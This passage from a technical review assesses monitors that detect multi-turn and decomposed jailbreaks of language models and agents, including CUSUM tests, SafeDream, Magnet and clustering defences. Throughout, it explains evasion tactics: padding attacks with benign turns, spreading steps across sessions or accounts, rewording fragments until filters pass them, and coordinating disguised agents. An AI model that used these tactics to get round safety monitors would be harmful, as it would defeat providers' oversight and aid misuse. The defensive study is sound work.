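| SafeDialBench | about 4,000 | 0.912 | 6.6% | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| SafeMTData | about 1,700 | 0.915 | 8.0% | 1.06 | 0.31 |

The five competing methods that judged each turn separately all had a negative average lead, meaning that on average they raised the alarm after the model had complied. The best competing method on each benchmark was TARS, which retrains the model to refuse.

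The lead depends heavily on where one puts the compliance point. Under a stricter definition, which counts a flag from any one of the three classifiers as harm, SafeDream's lead on XGuard-Train falls from 1.11 turns to −1.53, so on average the alarm comes after the compliance point. SafeDream still beats every rival in the comparison on this definition.

To find out what each component contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time on XGuard-Train:

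| Version | Recall | False positives | Lead (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |

They conclude that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms, but the figures support only a weaker claim. Without CUSUM, the system caught more attacks, caught them earlier and flagged more innocent conversations, which also happens when one lowers a threshold. A fair comparison would hold both versions to a 7.9 percent false-positive rate and compare recall and lead. The last row suggests that the versions also differed in other ways, because false positives rose when simulated futures were removed. Simulated futures can only add alarms to those from CUSUM, so removing them should not have had this effect unless the threshold or the trained risk score also changed.

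A simple threshold may do about as well in conversations of this kind. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) compares one with two versions of E-valuator, the sequential test for agents described above. One version of E-valuator caught the most attacks in Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, where people were paid to provoke harmful answers, but the threshold caught more on FineHarm, a set of single exchanges scored token by token. The threshold raised its alarms earlier on both datasets. However, the delay counts only the attacks that a monitor caught, so E-valuator may look slower on the red-team data partly because it caught some harder ones. Llama Guard scored the whole conversation up to each turn, so each score already included the evidence from earlier turns before any test combined the scores.

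SafeDream's score has the same property, since the hidden state reflects every earlier turn. Adding the scores can therefore count an early suspicious message again at each later turn. The score also poorly approximates a likelihood ratio between attackers and benign users, because SafeDream trains it to predict whether the three classifiers would call the current reply harmful. An attacker's harmless opening therefore gets the same label as a benign user's. Benign scores also average zero, because the system subtracts the benign average, and this has the consequences for long streams described above.

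Most of CUSUM's advantage over a plain sum comes when harmful turns follow a long innocent stretch, and XGuard-Train's conversations average only about five turns. At that length, a false-positive rate of one benign conversation in thirteen means a run length of roughly 60 turns between false alarms. Ordinary traffic would presumably trigger fewer, because these benign conversations shared their topics with attacks.

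SafeDream shows that the order of the turns can carry evidence, since shuffling them lowered the AUC from 0.908 to 0.633. In a decomposed attack, the order may carry no such evidence. If every reply also looks benign, the attack has no compliance point, so SafeDream's labels and its measure of lead would both be undefined.

### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a test of CUSUM or the SPRT on decomposed attacks that run across several sessions. The closest work uses other methods. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, built a benchmark of 26 types of cross-session attack and gave a language model a limited memory of the most suspicious fragments. *Magnet* argues against using any single running score for detecting these attacks, because a detector that scores each piece and then discards it has to judge that piece before the others arrive. This objection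 does not apply to a CUSUM that scores each step given the earlier ones, as in the example of requests A and B.

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) cites CUSUM as an inspiration but leaves out the part that deals with a long innocent past. Its formula is meant for filters that must run too quickly to call a language model. It takes the highest score of any turn, adds 0.45 times the share of turns that match a suspicious pattern, adds bonuses for variety, escalation and repetition, and blocks the conversation if the total reaches 0.7. Four turns that each score 0.5 for the same pattern give a total of 0.95. If sixteen innocent turns come first, the share falls to a fifth and the total to 0.59, so the attack gets through. Corll reports 90.8 percent recall on attacks assembled from known jailbreak phrases, with a false-positive rate of 1.2 percent. Fifteen of the 54 missed attacks had benign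 opening turns that lowered the share. On SafeMTData, where SafeDream reached an AUC of 0.915, the formula detected none of the attacks because they contain no suspicious phrases.

### Monitoring the model instead of the user

Xie proposes change-point detection for a different target, the deployed model. Each interaction is scored for some property, such as accuracy, safety or refusal. The operator learns how the score normally behaves, computes a statistic from the scores so far, and raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a limit chosen to control false alarms. The operator could then recalibrate the system, send cases to human reviewers or suspend a feature. Because interactions depend on one another, Xie suggests looking for changes in how the next score depends on the past, as well as in its average. The article is a discussion piece for statisticians and contains no experiment.

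The proposal matters for detecting attackers because the two kinds of change can look alike. Suppose a detector treats refusals as weak evidence of misuse, and the provider releases a new model version that refuses twice as often. Thousands of accounts would begin to accumulate evidence on the same day, even though their users were behaving as before. A monitor on the whole system would reveal the common cause. Xie writes that after such a change, the operator may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them.

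### Brief attacks, interrupted attacks and new projects

CUSUM suits a change that lasts, but the invented passages in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* lasted only about 11 tokens on average. The best CUSUM took 11.5 tokens to react to the passages it caught. At a run length of 100 tokens, it caught 24 percent of the invented passages. If each miss counts as a delay of all the tokens that remained, the delay for the detectors in the study rises to between 56 and 66 tokens.

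Some detectors are designed to ignore brief suspicious phases. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes one that raises an alarm only after its score has stayed above the threshold for three consecutive steps, so that a single chance crossing doesn't trigger it. An attacker whose suspicious steps never come three in a row could avoid detection, unless the score carries over from step to step.

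Benign steps in the middle of an attack weaken CUSUM because they subtract evidence. If benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a benign step subtracts as much on average as a harmful one adds. Pramod and colleagues made their decomposed attacks harder to detect by inserting a benign request into each gap between harmful ones with probability one half. A seven-step attack then contains three extra requests on average, and at 0.50 nats per step its total evidence falls from 3.5 nats to 2. If an attacker alternates harmful and benign requests, the total doesn't grow on average.

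A provider can tune the test to interrupted attacks by replacing $p$ with a mixture, such as one in which only a tenth of the attacker's steps are harmful. Benign steps then count for much less, but so do harmful ones. The evidence falls from 0.50 nats per step to about 0.007, and the detection delay grows to between one and two thousand steps, of which one or two hundred are harmful.

The change point can be hard to define. In one of the conversations that Pramod and colleagues use, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A detector that raises the alarm at message 20 is six messages late if harm began with the draft, but five messages early if it began with the commitment to send. Language models that rated 40 such conversations agreed on the exact message where harm began in only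 67.5 percent of cases. The monitors in that study mostly flagged too early, whereas a slow CUSUM flags too late. When allowed to flag 10 percent of benign conversations, the monitors that judged the agent's actions put their first flag inside the harm window in only 33 to 50 percent of attacks. Nearly all of the misplaced flags came too early, often on preparatory steps.

Innocent people also change what they do. A programmer who has spent a year building web shops might get a job testing networks for weaknesses, and their requests would change overnight. If the detector compares each account only with its own past and treats any change as evidence of harmful intent, it will flag the programmer and almost everyone else who starts a new project. Comparing new requests with a model of attackers' behaviour helps, because a move from web shops to poetry then raises no suspicion. However, the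 programmer's new requests may still resemble an attacker's more than an average user's.

The guaranteed run length does not cover this case, because it assumes that benign steps keep following $q$. If the new work moves the programmer's scores exactly halfway between the typical benign user's and the typical attacker's, the CUSUM total drifts neither up nor down. With normally distributed scores at 0.50 nats and the threshold of 13.8, the average run length drops from more than a million steps to about 220, so a busy tester could trigger a false alarm every week. A reviewer can clear the account and let the detector learn the new work as normal, but the detector will then have far less evidence of a theft if someone later steals the account and uses it to attack a network.

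## Monitors that read the history instead of adding scores

CUSUM and the SPRT keep one number per account, so a detector that uses them can score each request, add the score to the total and delete the text. But if a request matters only in combination with another that arrives a month later, the detector can no longer compare the two. A monitor that keeps the requests, or a digest of them, can judge them together, so it can in principle handle the earlier example of requests A and B.

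Most studies of these monitors report the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An F1 of 1 means the detector caught every attack and flagged nothing else. Like precision, F1 rises with the share of attacks in the test set, so scores from different benchmarks are not comparable.

### The whole conversation

The simplest design judges the whole conversation again after each new request. Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used a small language model to do this and tested it on DecomposedHarm, their collection of 4,634 tasks and the source of the seven-step attacks discussed above. The monitor stopped 93 percent of the attacks. They report that it also cost 90 percent less than a reasoning model in the same role and took half as long, and they call this kind of monitoring "surprisingly easy".

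A defence rate counts only attacks, so a monitor that blocked every conversation would score 100 percent. The 93 percent therefore means little without the share of benign conversations the same monitor blocks. Pramod and colleagues measured a high AUC on cases from this collection, which provides some independent support. The monitor is also a general model with a carefully written prompt, not a classifier trained on the collection, so it had little opportunity to learn quirks in how the conversations were written.

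Rereading takes more computation as the history grows. If all requests have the same length, a monitor that rereads the whole history at each of $n$ requests reads $n(n+1)/2$ request-lengths in total, which is 28 for a seven-step conversation and 80,200 for an account with 400 requests. A provider can avoid much of the repetition by storing the model's intermediate results for text that hasn't changed, but a busy account's history will eventually be too long for a model to process at once.

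Giving a monitor more text can also make its verdict worse. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested four language models as monitors, giving them either the whole conversation or only the last five turns. With only the last five turns, F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.51 for Llama Guard 4, from 0.58 to 0.65 for GPT-5 nano, and from 0.65 to 0.67 for Granite Guardian, while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.51. The researchers attribute the difference to harmless opening turns diluting the signal. But an attacker can easily defeat such a short window by adding harmless turns between the steps of the attack.

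### A selection of messages

A provider can instead keep only the messages that look most suspicious, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues did with their buffer. Azarafrooz's benchmark, CSTM-Bench, tests this idea across sessions. Each of its 54 scenarios gives an AI agent a job, such as customer support, and a written policy on what the agent must not do. In 26 scenarios, an attack is spread across several sessions that also contain ordinary work. Another 14 contain only ordinary work. The last 14 contain innocent work arranged to look like an attack, such as a long series of approvals followed by one more request.

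The detector selects messages by comparing them with sentences that comply with the policy, which a language model writes beforehand. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the detector fits a bell-shaped distribution to these lists. It keeps a new message only if the message lies farther from the centre than 90 percent of the compliant sentences. It holds up to 50 messages and merges the most similar ones when it is full. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reads the selected messages and gives a verdict.

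Azarafrooz compared this with the same model reading each session separately and reading every message in order. Claude Opus 4.7 then reworded the sessions that the single-session reader had flagged, until that reader let most of them through, and all three readers tried again:

| What the model reads | Attacks caught | Caught after rewording | Ordinary work flagged | Lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
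| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Every message | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The selection | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The original attacks were barely decomposed, because the model could recognise at least one session in each as harmful on its own. After rewording, 12 attacks had no such session. Reading the selection caught six of those 12, and reading the full log caught five. Most of the selection's advantage comes from the other 14 attacks, which still had a recognisably harmful session. Reading the selection caught 13 of them, and reading the full log caught eight. The selection therefore seems useful for keeping one suspicious session from getting lost among innocent ones, which is a different task from recognising sessions that are harmful only in combination.

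The experiment doesn't really test limited memory either. No attack scenario has more than 40 messages, so a buffer with room for 50 never filled up. The conditions differed in the filter, the order of the messages and the instructions to the model, which Azarafrooz adapted for the selection. Lack of space also doesn't explain why the full log failed, since the longest log took up about 15 percent of what the model can read.

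The numbers are small, and Azarafrooz says to treat them as directional. On the reworded attacks, the verdicts based on the selection and on the full log differ in eight cases, and the one based on the selection is right in seven. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. All the benign work is synthetic, but it came from the same generator as the attacks and has the same kind of padding. The selection was fitted to the policies and not to the scenarios, so the result is unlikely to come from a learned artefact. The results don't establish whether real customers' work resembles these scenarios.

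### A summary that is updated at every turn

DeepContext keeps no messages at all. A small language model turns each user message into a list of numbers, and a recurrent network combines this list with a state of 2,048 numbers that it carries from turn to turn:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + z_t\odot(c_t - s_{t-1}).$$

Here $s_{t-1}$ is the old state, and $c_t$ is a proposed new state computed from the old one and the latest message. Each entry of $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how far the corresponding entry of the state moves from its old value towards the proposed one. A classifier then scores the state together with the latest message. The design resembles CUSUM, but it has 2,048 running totals instead of one, and its update rule is learned from 437,058 conversations. It takes 19 milliseconds per turn, regardless of the conversation's length.

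Albrethsen and colleagues tested the monitor on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 benign conversations. Its recall was 0.83 and its precision was 0.86, which implies that it flagged about 3.5 percent of the benign conversations. Its F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best competing guard.

However, the detector could have done well without tracking intent. The benign conversations came from four datasets of ordinary chats, instructions and software calls, and the attacks came from six collections of jailbreaks. A classifier can separate these by style, and the training data included other samples from some of the same datasets. The attacks were also longer, with a median of seven turns compared with four. *SafeDream*'s test was stricter because its benign conversations matched the attacks' topics.

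It is also unclear how much the memory contributed. DeepContext had the highest F1 (0.98) on a benchmark of single prompts too, where there are no earlier messages to remember, so part of its lead on conversations may come from classifying individual messages better. Its test attacks escalate within one conversation, so they provide little evidence about how well it detects decomposed attacks. The researchers work for the company that develops the system.

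### An inventory of what the user has obtained

Natalie Isak and Matthew Dressman, who developed *Magnet*, think detectors should not depend on how suspicious a message looks. Someone who wants a login page can always say it is for a website migration. Their system instead records what each session produced.

Experts first list the components that each type of attack requires. Phishing, for example, might need a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. A language model reads the assistant's output from session $j$ and fills in a vector $v_j$, with a 1 for every component that the session produced and a 0 for the rest. The user's inventory is the union of all sessions:

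$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n.$$

The system flags the user once $V$ contains a chosen fraction of the components of any one attack. Benign sessions cannot remove a component from the inventory, so they do not dilute the evidence as they do in CUSUM.

Isak and Dressman first measured whether spreading an attack over sessions helps the attacker. They gave nine models the subtasks of two attacks, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, 20 times in each of three forms. The success rate was 18.7 percent when one prompt contained all the subtasks, 26 percent when they came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4 percent when each went to a fresh session. This is a cleaner comparison than the ones with DecompBench and BSD, where the undivided task also stated its harmful goal, because only the way the subtasks were delivered changed. A run counted as a success if it earned half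 the points on a checklist, so some successes were incomplete. Splitting made no meaningful difference for two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

They then compared three detectors on 336 cases. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to the following counts if half of the cases were attacks:

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 168) | False flags (of 168) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 75 | 3 | 61.0% |
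| The 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 | 81.8% |
| Inventory | 126 | 6 | 84.0% |

Both detectors that combine sessions do far better than the one that doesn't. They differ from each other by five attacks, too few to show that an inventory beats a selection. According to the paper's introduction, benign sessions weaken the selection, but in the results none of the three detectors does much worse when the researchers add them.

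Repeating one attack session 25 times reduced the selection's recall from 59 to 43 percent as the copies crowded out other messages. The inventory's recall also fell, from 73 to 66 percent, which is odd because repeating a session cannot remove a component from a union. The model that fills in the vectors may have given different answers for the same material.

The benign cases were failed attacks and real ChatGPT conversations from a public collection called WildChat. The WildChat conversations are easy to recognise as benign because they differ from the attacks in both subject and style. The failed attacks are harder, but their label is strange. If someone tried to build a phishing kit and didn't get enough of it, the case counts as benign and flagging it counts as an error. This labelling favours a detector that counts components. *Magnet* was not trained on any of these cases, so it can't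 have learned an artefact from them.

It had a different advantage, in that its list of components covered the attacks in the test. It misses any attack that no expert has written down in advance. Isak and Dressman compare this to signature-based detection, in which a virus scanner looks for known viruses, and leave discovering new attack plans to future work.

An inventory that never removes entries can also flag innocent users. Suppose an attack needs three components, and a web developer has a 1 in 200 chance of producing each of them in any session, independently of the others. The chance that the developer's inventory contains all three is about 0.1 percent after 20 sessions and 25 percent after 200. The dilution test doesn't measure this problem, because it added benign sessions only to attacks.

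### A graph of linked events

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) looks for connections between an agent's actions. It starts from 24 real campaigns described by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others, including the espionage operation GTG-1002. There is direct evidence that the attackers used a language model in 13 of the campaigns, and in the rest their use of one is inferred or unconfirmed. The researchers wrote prompts that recreate each campaign, and Claude split them into 4 to 16 fragments, so the splits are not the attackers' own. Other models reworded the fragments until a safety model accepted them, and an agent carried them out in a sealed-off environment with mock targets.

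Every tool call and result becomes a node in a graph. The detector links two nodes if one is the result of the other, or if they belong to the same session, mention the same file or address, or have nearly identical arguments. Linked nodes form candidate chains, and a classifier gives each node a probability of belonging to an attack. The best of seven classifiers, a neural network in which each node's score depends on its neighbours, reached an F1 of 0.96. The worst, which used only a summary of each node's immediate neighbours, scored 0.88.

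Those figures cover all campaigns together. When Mehta and colleagues tested the best classifier on one campaign at a time, against all of the benign events, its F1 ranged from 0.81 down to 0.06. Campaigns with few events scored lowest, because the number of false flags stays the same while there are fewer campaign events to find. The test also used new variants of campaigns that were in the training data, so it does not show how well the detector would recognise a new campaign.

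The classifier uses the type of tool, whether the call succeeded, the number of bytes sent and returned, the position in the session and similar facts about neighbouring events. It has no access to the text of the requests, so it takes little compute and careful wording alone won't fool it. But relying on these facts also makes artefacts a serious concern. The attack logs come from real runs, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the benign logs, including the output of tools that never ran, so the classifier may have learned to tell real logs from invented ones.

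Mehta and colleagues' first benign set consisted of unconnected sessions and was "almost trivially separable" from the attacks. They then matched chain length and output size more closely, although a bug produced too many chains of length eight. They acknowledge that other differences may remain. Running benign tasks in the same environment would have removed most of the doubt, but they judged it too expensive. Until somebody does this, the F1 of 0.96 is weak evidence that the detector recognises attacks.

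The researchers also created some of the links themselves. To make the fragments fit together, they usually had one fragment save its result to a file that the next one opened, and the detector treats a shared file as one kind of link. An attacker who copies results from one session to the next by hand would leave fewer links.

### Why monitoring can look easy

Chen and colleagues' optimism is compatible with the less encouraging findings because their monitor has an easier task. Attacks in DecomposedHarm usually have only a few steps, which all appear in one conversation, in the right order and in plain language. The monitor doesn't have to find the steps among other traffic or work out who sent them.

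Sun and colleagues make the same distinction. They point out that earlier monitors, including the one for DecomposedHarm, succeeded when they had access to the history in which the attacker collected the answers. In their own experiments, the provider cannot link the attacker's identities, and nearly every attack gets through. In an intermediate case, with many sessions but one known user, *Magnet* missed a quarter of the attacks. *TwinGate* (2026), a defence for traffic that a provider cannot trace to individual users, reports that a comparison monitor, which reads a window of requests, wrongly flagged more than 10 percent of benign requests.

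It also matters whether the steps are in plain language. Hu and Wang's monitor had every piece of a hidden program but blocked nothing, because it did not decode them. It probably also helps that a monitor's only task is to judge. The Gemini and Kimi agents in *MOSAIC-Bench* could also look back at the whole conversation, but they were doing the work themselves and continued with it.

### Compared with the statistical tests

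The designs differ in what they store, how much work each new step requires and what they can tell a human reviewer:

| Detector | Stored for each account | Work for a new step | What a reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT or CUSUM | One number | Score the step and add it | The size of the total and, with CUSUM, an estimated start |
| Whole conversation | All the text | Read everything again | A written reason |
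| Selection | Up to 50 messages | Score the message, read the selection | The messages and a written reason |
| Recurrent state | 2,048 numbers | One short calculation | A probability |
| Inventory | One bit per component | Read each session once | A list of components |
| Event graph | Events and their links | Add links and classify | A chain of events |

The inventory gives the reviewer the most useful explanation, because a person can check a claim like "two of three components of a phishing attack" in the logs. A language model's written reason is easier to read, but it may not be what produced the verdict. A person can't interpret the 2,048 numbers of a recurrent state.

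Only the statistical tests have a mathematical limit on false alarms, which holds if the provider's model of benign users is right. For the other designs, the provider has to measure the false alarm rate. The measurement has to cover whole conversations, because a monitor that rereads the conversation after every request has many chances to raise a false alarm.

### Combining the two

A monitor that reads the history can supply the scores for a sequential test. Suppose that after $n$ steps it puts the probability that the account belongs to an attacker at $\pi_n$. By Bayes' rule, the evidence in step $n$, given everything before it, is the change in the log-odds:

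$$\ell_n = \ln\frac{\pi_n}{1-\pi_n} - \ln\frac{\pi_{n-1}}{1-\pi_{n-1}}.$$

If the probability starts at 0.1 percent and goes to 0.2, 1, 1 and 9 percent over four steps, the log-odds change by 0.7, 1.6, 0 and 2.3 nats. The test has to add these changes. *SafeDream* instead adds the log-odds themselves, which already contain the earlier evidence, so it counts that evidence more than once.

This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and a language model's often aren't. The provider can instead set the threshold from the totals of past benign streams, much as Sadhuka and colleagues did in *E-valuator*. The limit on false alarms then holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, as long as future benign users resemble past ones.

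Some defences against jailbreaks already have parts of this design. *TRACE* (2026) extracts cues from a dialogue and uses them to score two competing hypotheses, which is close in form to a likelihood ratio. It had the lowest attack success rate against six of seven multi-turn attack methods. In *THRD* (2026), one component infers the user's cumulative intent from the conversation. According to *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), THRD then combines the history, the risk of the current turn and an evaluation of the response into a single score that decays over time. The decay has a similar effect to CUSUM's floor at zero, because an innocent past gradually stops counting.

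A provider can also use a test that needs little compute to decide which accounts to read in full. *Magnet* cites a similar defence called Constitutional Classifiers++, which runs a light model on every message and a heavier one on doubtful cases. Suppose the scores carry 0.50 nats per step and the first test may forward 5 percent of benign accounts. It could then forward at most 84 percent of seven-step attacks, compared with 33 percent if it had to keep false positives to 0.1 percent on its own. If the full reading wrongly flags 2 percent of the benign accounts forwarded to it, the overall false-positive rate is again 0.1 percent.

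With weaker scores of 0.064 nats per step, the first test would send the reader only 24 percent of the attacks, and the reader would never see the rest. If the steps reveal harmful intent only in combination, as requests A and B do, the first test does no better than picking accounts at random. The calculation also assumes that the reader's mistakes are no more common among accounts that look suspicious to the first test. That is doubtful, because the hospital's security tester would look suspicious to both the test and the reader.

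Inventories could also benefit from a sequential test. The web developer in the example collects all three components because the inventory ignores when each one appeared. A provider could treat each new component as an observation and test whether components arrive faster than they do for ordinary developers. Three in one week would then count for much more than three in two years, although an attacker who could spread the work over two years would benefit too.

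## Tying steps together across accounts and providers

Every detector described so far needs a stream of steps, so somebody has to decide which steps come from the same source. That is easy when an attacker uses one account. If the attacker spreads the steps across ten accounts, the third premise can fail even if the first two hold.

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and each step provides 0.50 nats of evidence, the rate estimated earlier for a Llama Guard trained on the attack. If all the steps are on one account, the evidence adds up to 10 nats. With normally distributed scores and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per account, the best possible test would flag the attacker 92 percent of the time. If the attacker divides the steps evenly among ten accounts, each account has two steps and 1 nat of evidence, which raises odds of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 370. The provider then has a 5 percent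 chance of flagging any particular account and a 38 percent chance of flagging at least one of the ten, and each flag exposes only two of the 20 steps.

A provider that knew which ten accounts belonged together could add their totals and recover the 10 nats of evidence. Without that knowledge, it has to search about $3 \times 10^{33}$ possible groups of ten among 10,000 accounts. By the simplest bound, a detector that tested every group would need a threshold of about 77 nats to keep the expected number of false alarms to one or fewer. If something else, such as a shared payment card, had already sorted the accounts into 1,000 groups of ten, a threshold of 6.9 nats would be enough.

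Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, measured the same effect in groups of accounts that distort online ratings. Their detector first measures how far the ratings in a time interval depart from the usual pattern, without looking at who gave them. It then attributes the departure to the accounts that took part. The researchers kept the manipulated ratings fixed and varied only how often the attacker reused an account. The AUC for individual accounts rose from 0.500, which is chance, with the least reuse to 0.797 with the most.

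### An attack spread over many agents

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built what they believe is the first distributed agent attack in the research literature. A weak open model, gpt-oss-120b, coordinates the attack and is the only model given the goal. It assigns narrow tasks to agents running the stronger GPT-5.2, presents each task as ordinary engineering, and collects the results in a database. Every agent starts with an empty conversation and represents a separate account.

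The goals were ten hard puzzles from Cybench, a public set of security exercises. The coordinator solved none of them alone. With up to ten agents, it solved 36.7 percent when it disguised the jobs and 40.0 percent when it did not, so the disguise lowered the rate only slightly. Extra agents did not always help, since the rate was 23.3 percent with three and 20.0 percent with twenty. But with only ten puzzles, solving one more or one fewer changes the rate by ten points.

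The monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, read one agent's conversation at a time and judged whether the agent was working on a security task or an ordinary software task. When an attacker split a puzzle within a single conversation, the monitor nearly always detected it, on average while the attacker was still gaining access. It detected the distributed attacks only about 20 percent of the time, and those attacks could often get through almost the whole exploit before detection.

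### Grouping requests by subject

The researchers' defence does not try to work out who owns which account. It groups requests by what they are about, on the theory that the pieces of one attack inherit something recognisable from their common goal. Each new request goes through four stages:

1. The standard monitor gives the request a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1, based on its own conversation.
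2. The system embeds the conversation as a list of numbers $e$ and compares it with the centre $c_j$ of every existing cluster. The request joins the cluster with the highest similarity $\langle e, c_j \rangle$, or starts a new one if nothing is similar enough.
3. The cluster stores its suspicious entries, from any account, and drops duplicates.
4. If the request's own score is high, or if the $k$ highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious stored entries and allows or refuses it.

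The cluster's total is a little like a CUSUM kept for each subject instead of each account. But the scores are not log-likelihood ratios, so CUSUM's mathematical limits on false alarms do not apply, and the researchers tuned the thresholds on held-out data. Comparing a request with cluster centres takes far less work than comparing it with every earlier request. About 99 percent of requests took hardly any longer than under the standard monitor.

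For the main test, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid distributed attacks among benign conversations from collections of programming and web-browsing tasks:

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
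| 100 | Standard, looser threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering, looser threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The clustering monitor is better at every setting, but not by much. When it flags 1.47 percent of benign conversations, about 400 of 27,200, it still misses a third of the attacks. The standard monitor also does much better here than its 20 percent in the first test, probably because an attack now counts as caught once the monitor refuses any one of its requests. An attack split into many requests therefore gives even a monitor that doesn't retain earlier requests many chances to catch it.

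At the looser threshold, the clustering monitor's 99th-percentile detection time was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3 percent of attacks. Missed attacks count at their full length, so part of the gain in speed comes from catching more attacks.

The advantage shrank as benign traffic grew, possibly because of the escalation rule. Suppose that 1 benign request in 1,000 gets a moderately suspicious score, and that five such scores in one cluster trigger a review. A cluster of 500 benign requests will rarely reach five, but a cluster of 50,000 will contain about 50 such scores and be under review all the time. The provider then has to raise the threshold or make the clusters smaller, and either change makes it easier to miss an attack of only a few steps.

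The test also favored the method, because one attack program produced all the distributed attacks, using one genre of puzzle. Their pieces probably resembled one another more than those of unrelated attackers would. The test also provides little evidence about how the method would treat people like the hospital's security tester, whose requests would land in the same cluster as an attacker's. The reviewing model judges each request alongside other people's, so it could refuse the tester because of what strangers had asked.

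### Two months of red-teaming

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and cluster assignments, and they produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names.

The researchers found two weaknesses. First, the pieces of one attack could end up in several neighbouring clusters, none of which collected enough evidence for a prompt review, so the researchers matched each request to a set of related clusters instead of a single one. Second, ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms against later users. The final version therefore removes duplicates, ranks the stored entries by suspicion and shows the reviewing model only the top few.

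The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which someone split a task within one conversation. It also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82 percent) in which the attacker tried to mislead the reviewing model itself. Surprisingly, it caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because people who develop a jailbreak try many variants and carry them from one account to the next. The monitor flagged a request more often when there was more related activity in other sessions. Adding more history from the same conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand words.

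That last result should be weaker outside the laboratory, because the six people in the test, with about 190 names each, all worked on the same short list of tasks and so repeated themselves a great deal. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues concede that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### Ordinary users who move together

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* examines what a provider can learn from requests alone when it has no other way to link accounts. It focuses on distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. The test data were 17 weeks of real ChatGPT conversations with 50 cooperating accounts hidden among them. Detectors that looked for accounts whose topics shifted in the same direction at the same time caught campaigns based on a mathematics dataset in 86 to 100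 percent of weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2 percent. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost none in earlier weeks of the same traffic.

But the 50 accounts made up between 14 and 50 percent of all the accounts in a test window. At shares of 2.5 percent or less, no detector in the study both kept to its false-alarm limit and caught much. Attackers would make up a far smaller share of a large provider's accounts.

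Innocent coordination also sets a limit that no detector can beat. Students share a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. Suppose that an innocent group appears in a given week with probability $\pi$ and behaves exactly as the campaign would. Any test with a weekly false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ then catches the campaign with probability at most

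$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If such a group turns up one week in ten, a provider that accepts a 1 percent false-alarm rate can catch the campaign at most 10 percent of the time. In the study, an innocent team running a standard mathematics test on the model from three or ten accounts set off the main detector in about 80 percent of weeks, as often as real distillation did.

Decomposed attacks are harder to find this way than distillation. A distiller sends thousands of similar requests, whereas someone who wants a phishing kit might ask for a login page, a polite email and advice on web hosting. Those three requests serve the same purpose but have little subject matter in common, so a system that groups requests by subject may put them in three different groups.

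Requests seem more useful for extending a known group of accounts than for discovering a new one. When given 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, the method in *The Limits of Query Monitoring* recovered 96 to 100 percent of the full set, although it used favourable thresholds and was given the campaign's size. Research on social media suggests the same. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) compared the similarity of pairs of accounts with the similarity expected by chance, given the accounts' activity and the popularity of their material. On nine sets of labelled influence operations, with over 152,000 accounts, detection improved when the evidence from several kinds of similarity and several partner accounts was multiplied together.

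A provider can also slow down a suspected group at random times and watch whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this test detected every campaign that reassigned its work, but it took twelve weeks and also flagged 82 to 98 percent of innocent teams with a backup account.

### Payment cards, devices, addresses and identity documents

Most providers therefore start from information about the account. *Magnet*, the inventory system described above, assumes that the attacker has only one user ID. Its developers name payment methods, device fingerprints, login tokens and network addresses as links that are harder to spread across accounts, and they leave testing them to future work. Each link has its own blind spots and its own cost to people who have done nothing wrong:

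| Link | Where it misleads | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Families and firms share cards, and attackers use stolen or virtual ones | Ties every question to a legal name |
| Device fingerprint | Several people use one library or office computer | Follows people between accounts they keep apart on purpose |
| Network address | A whole university can share a few addresses, and proxies hide the real one | Reveals roughly where somebody is |
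| Verified identity | Attackers use false or borrowed identities | Ends anonymous use and creates a store of identity documents |

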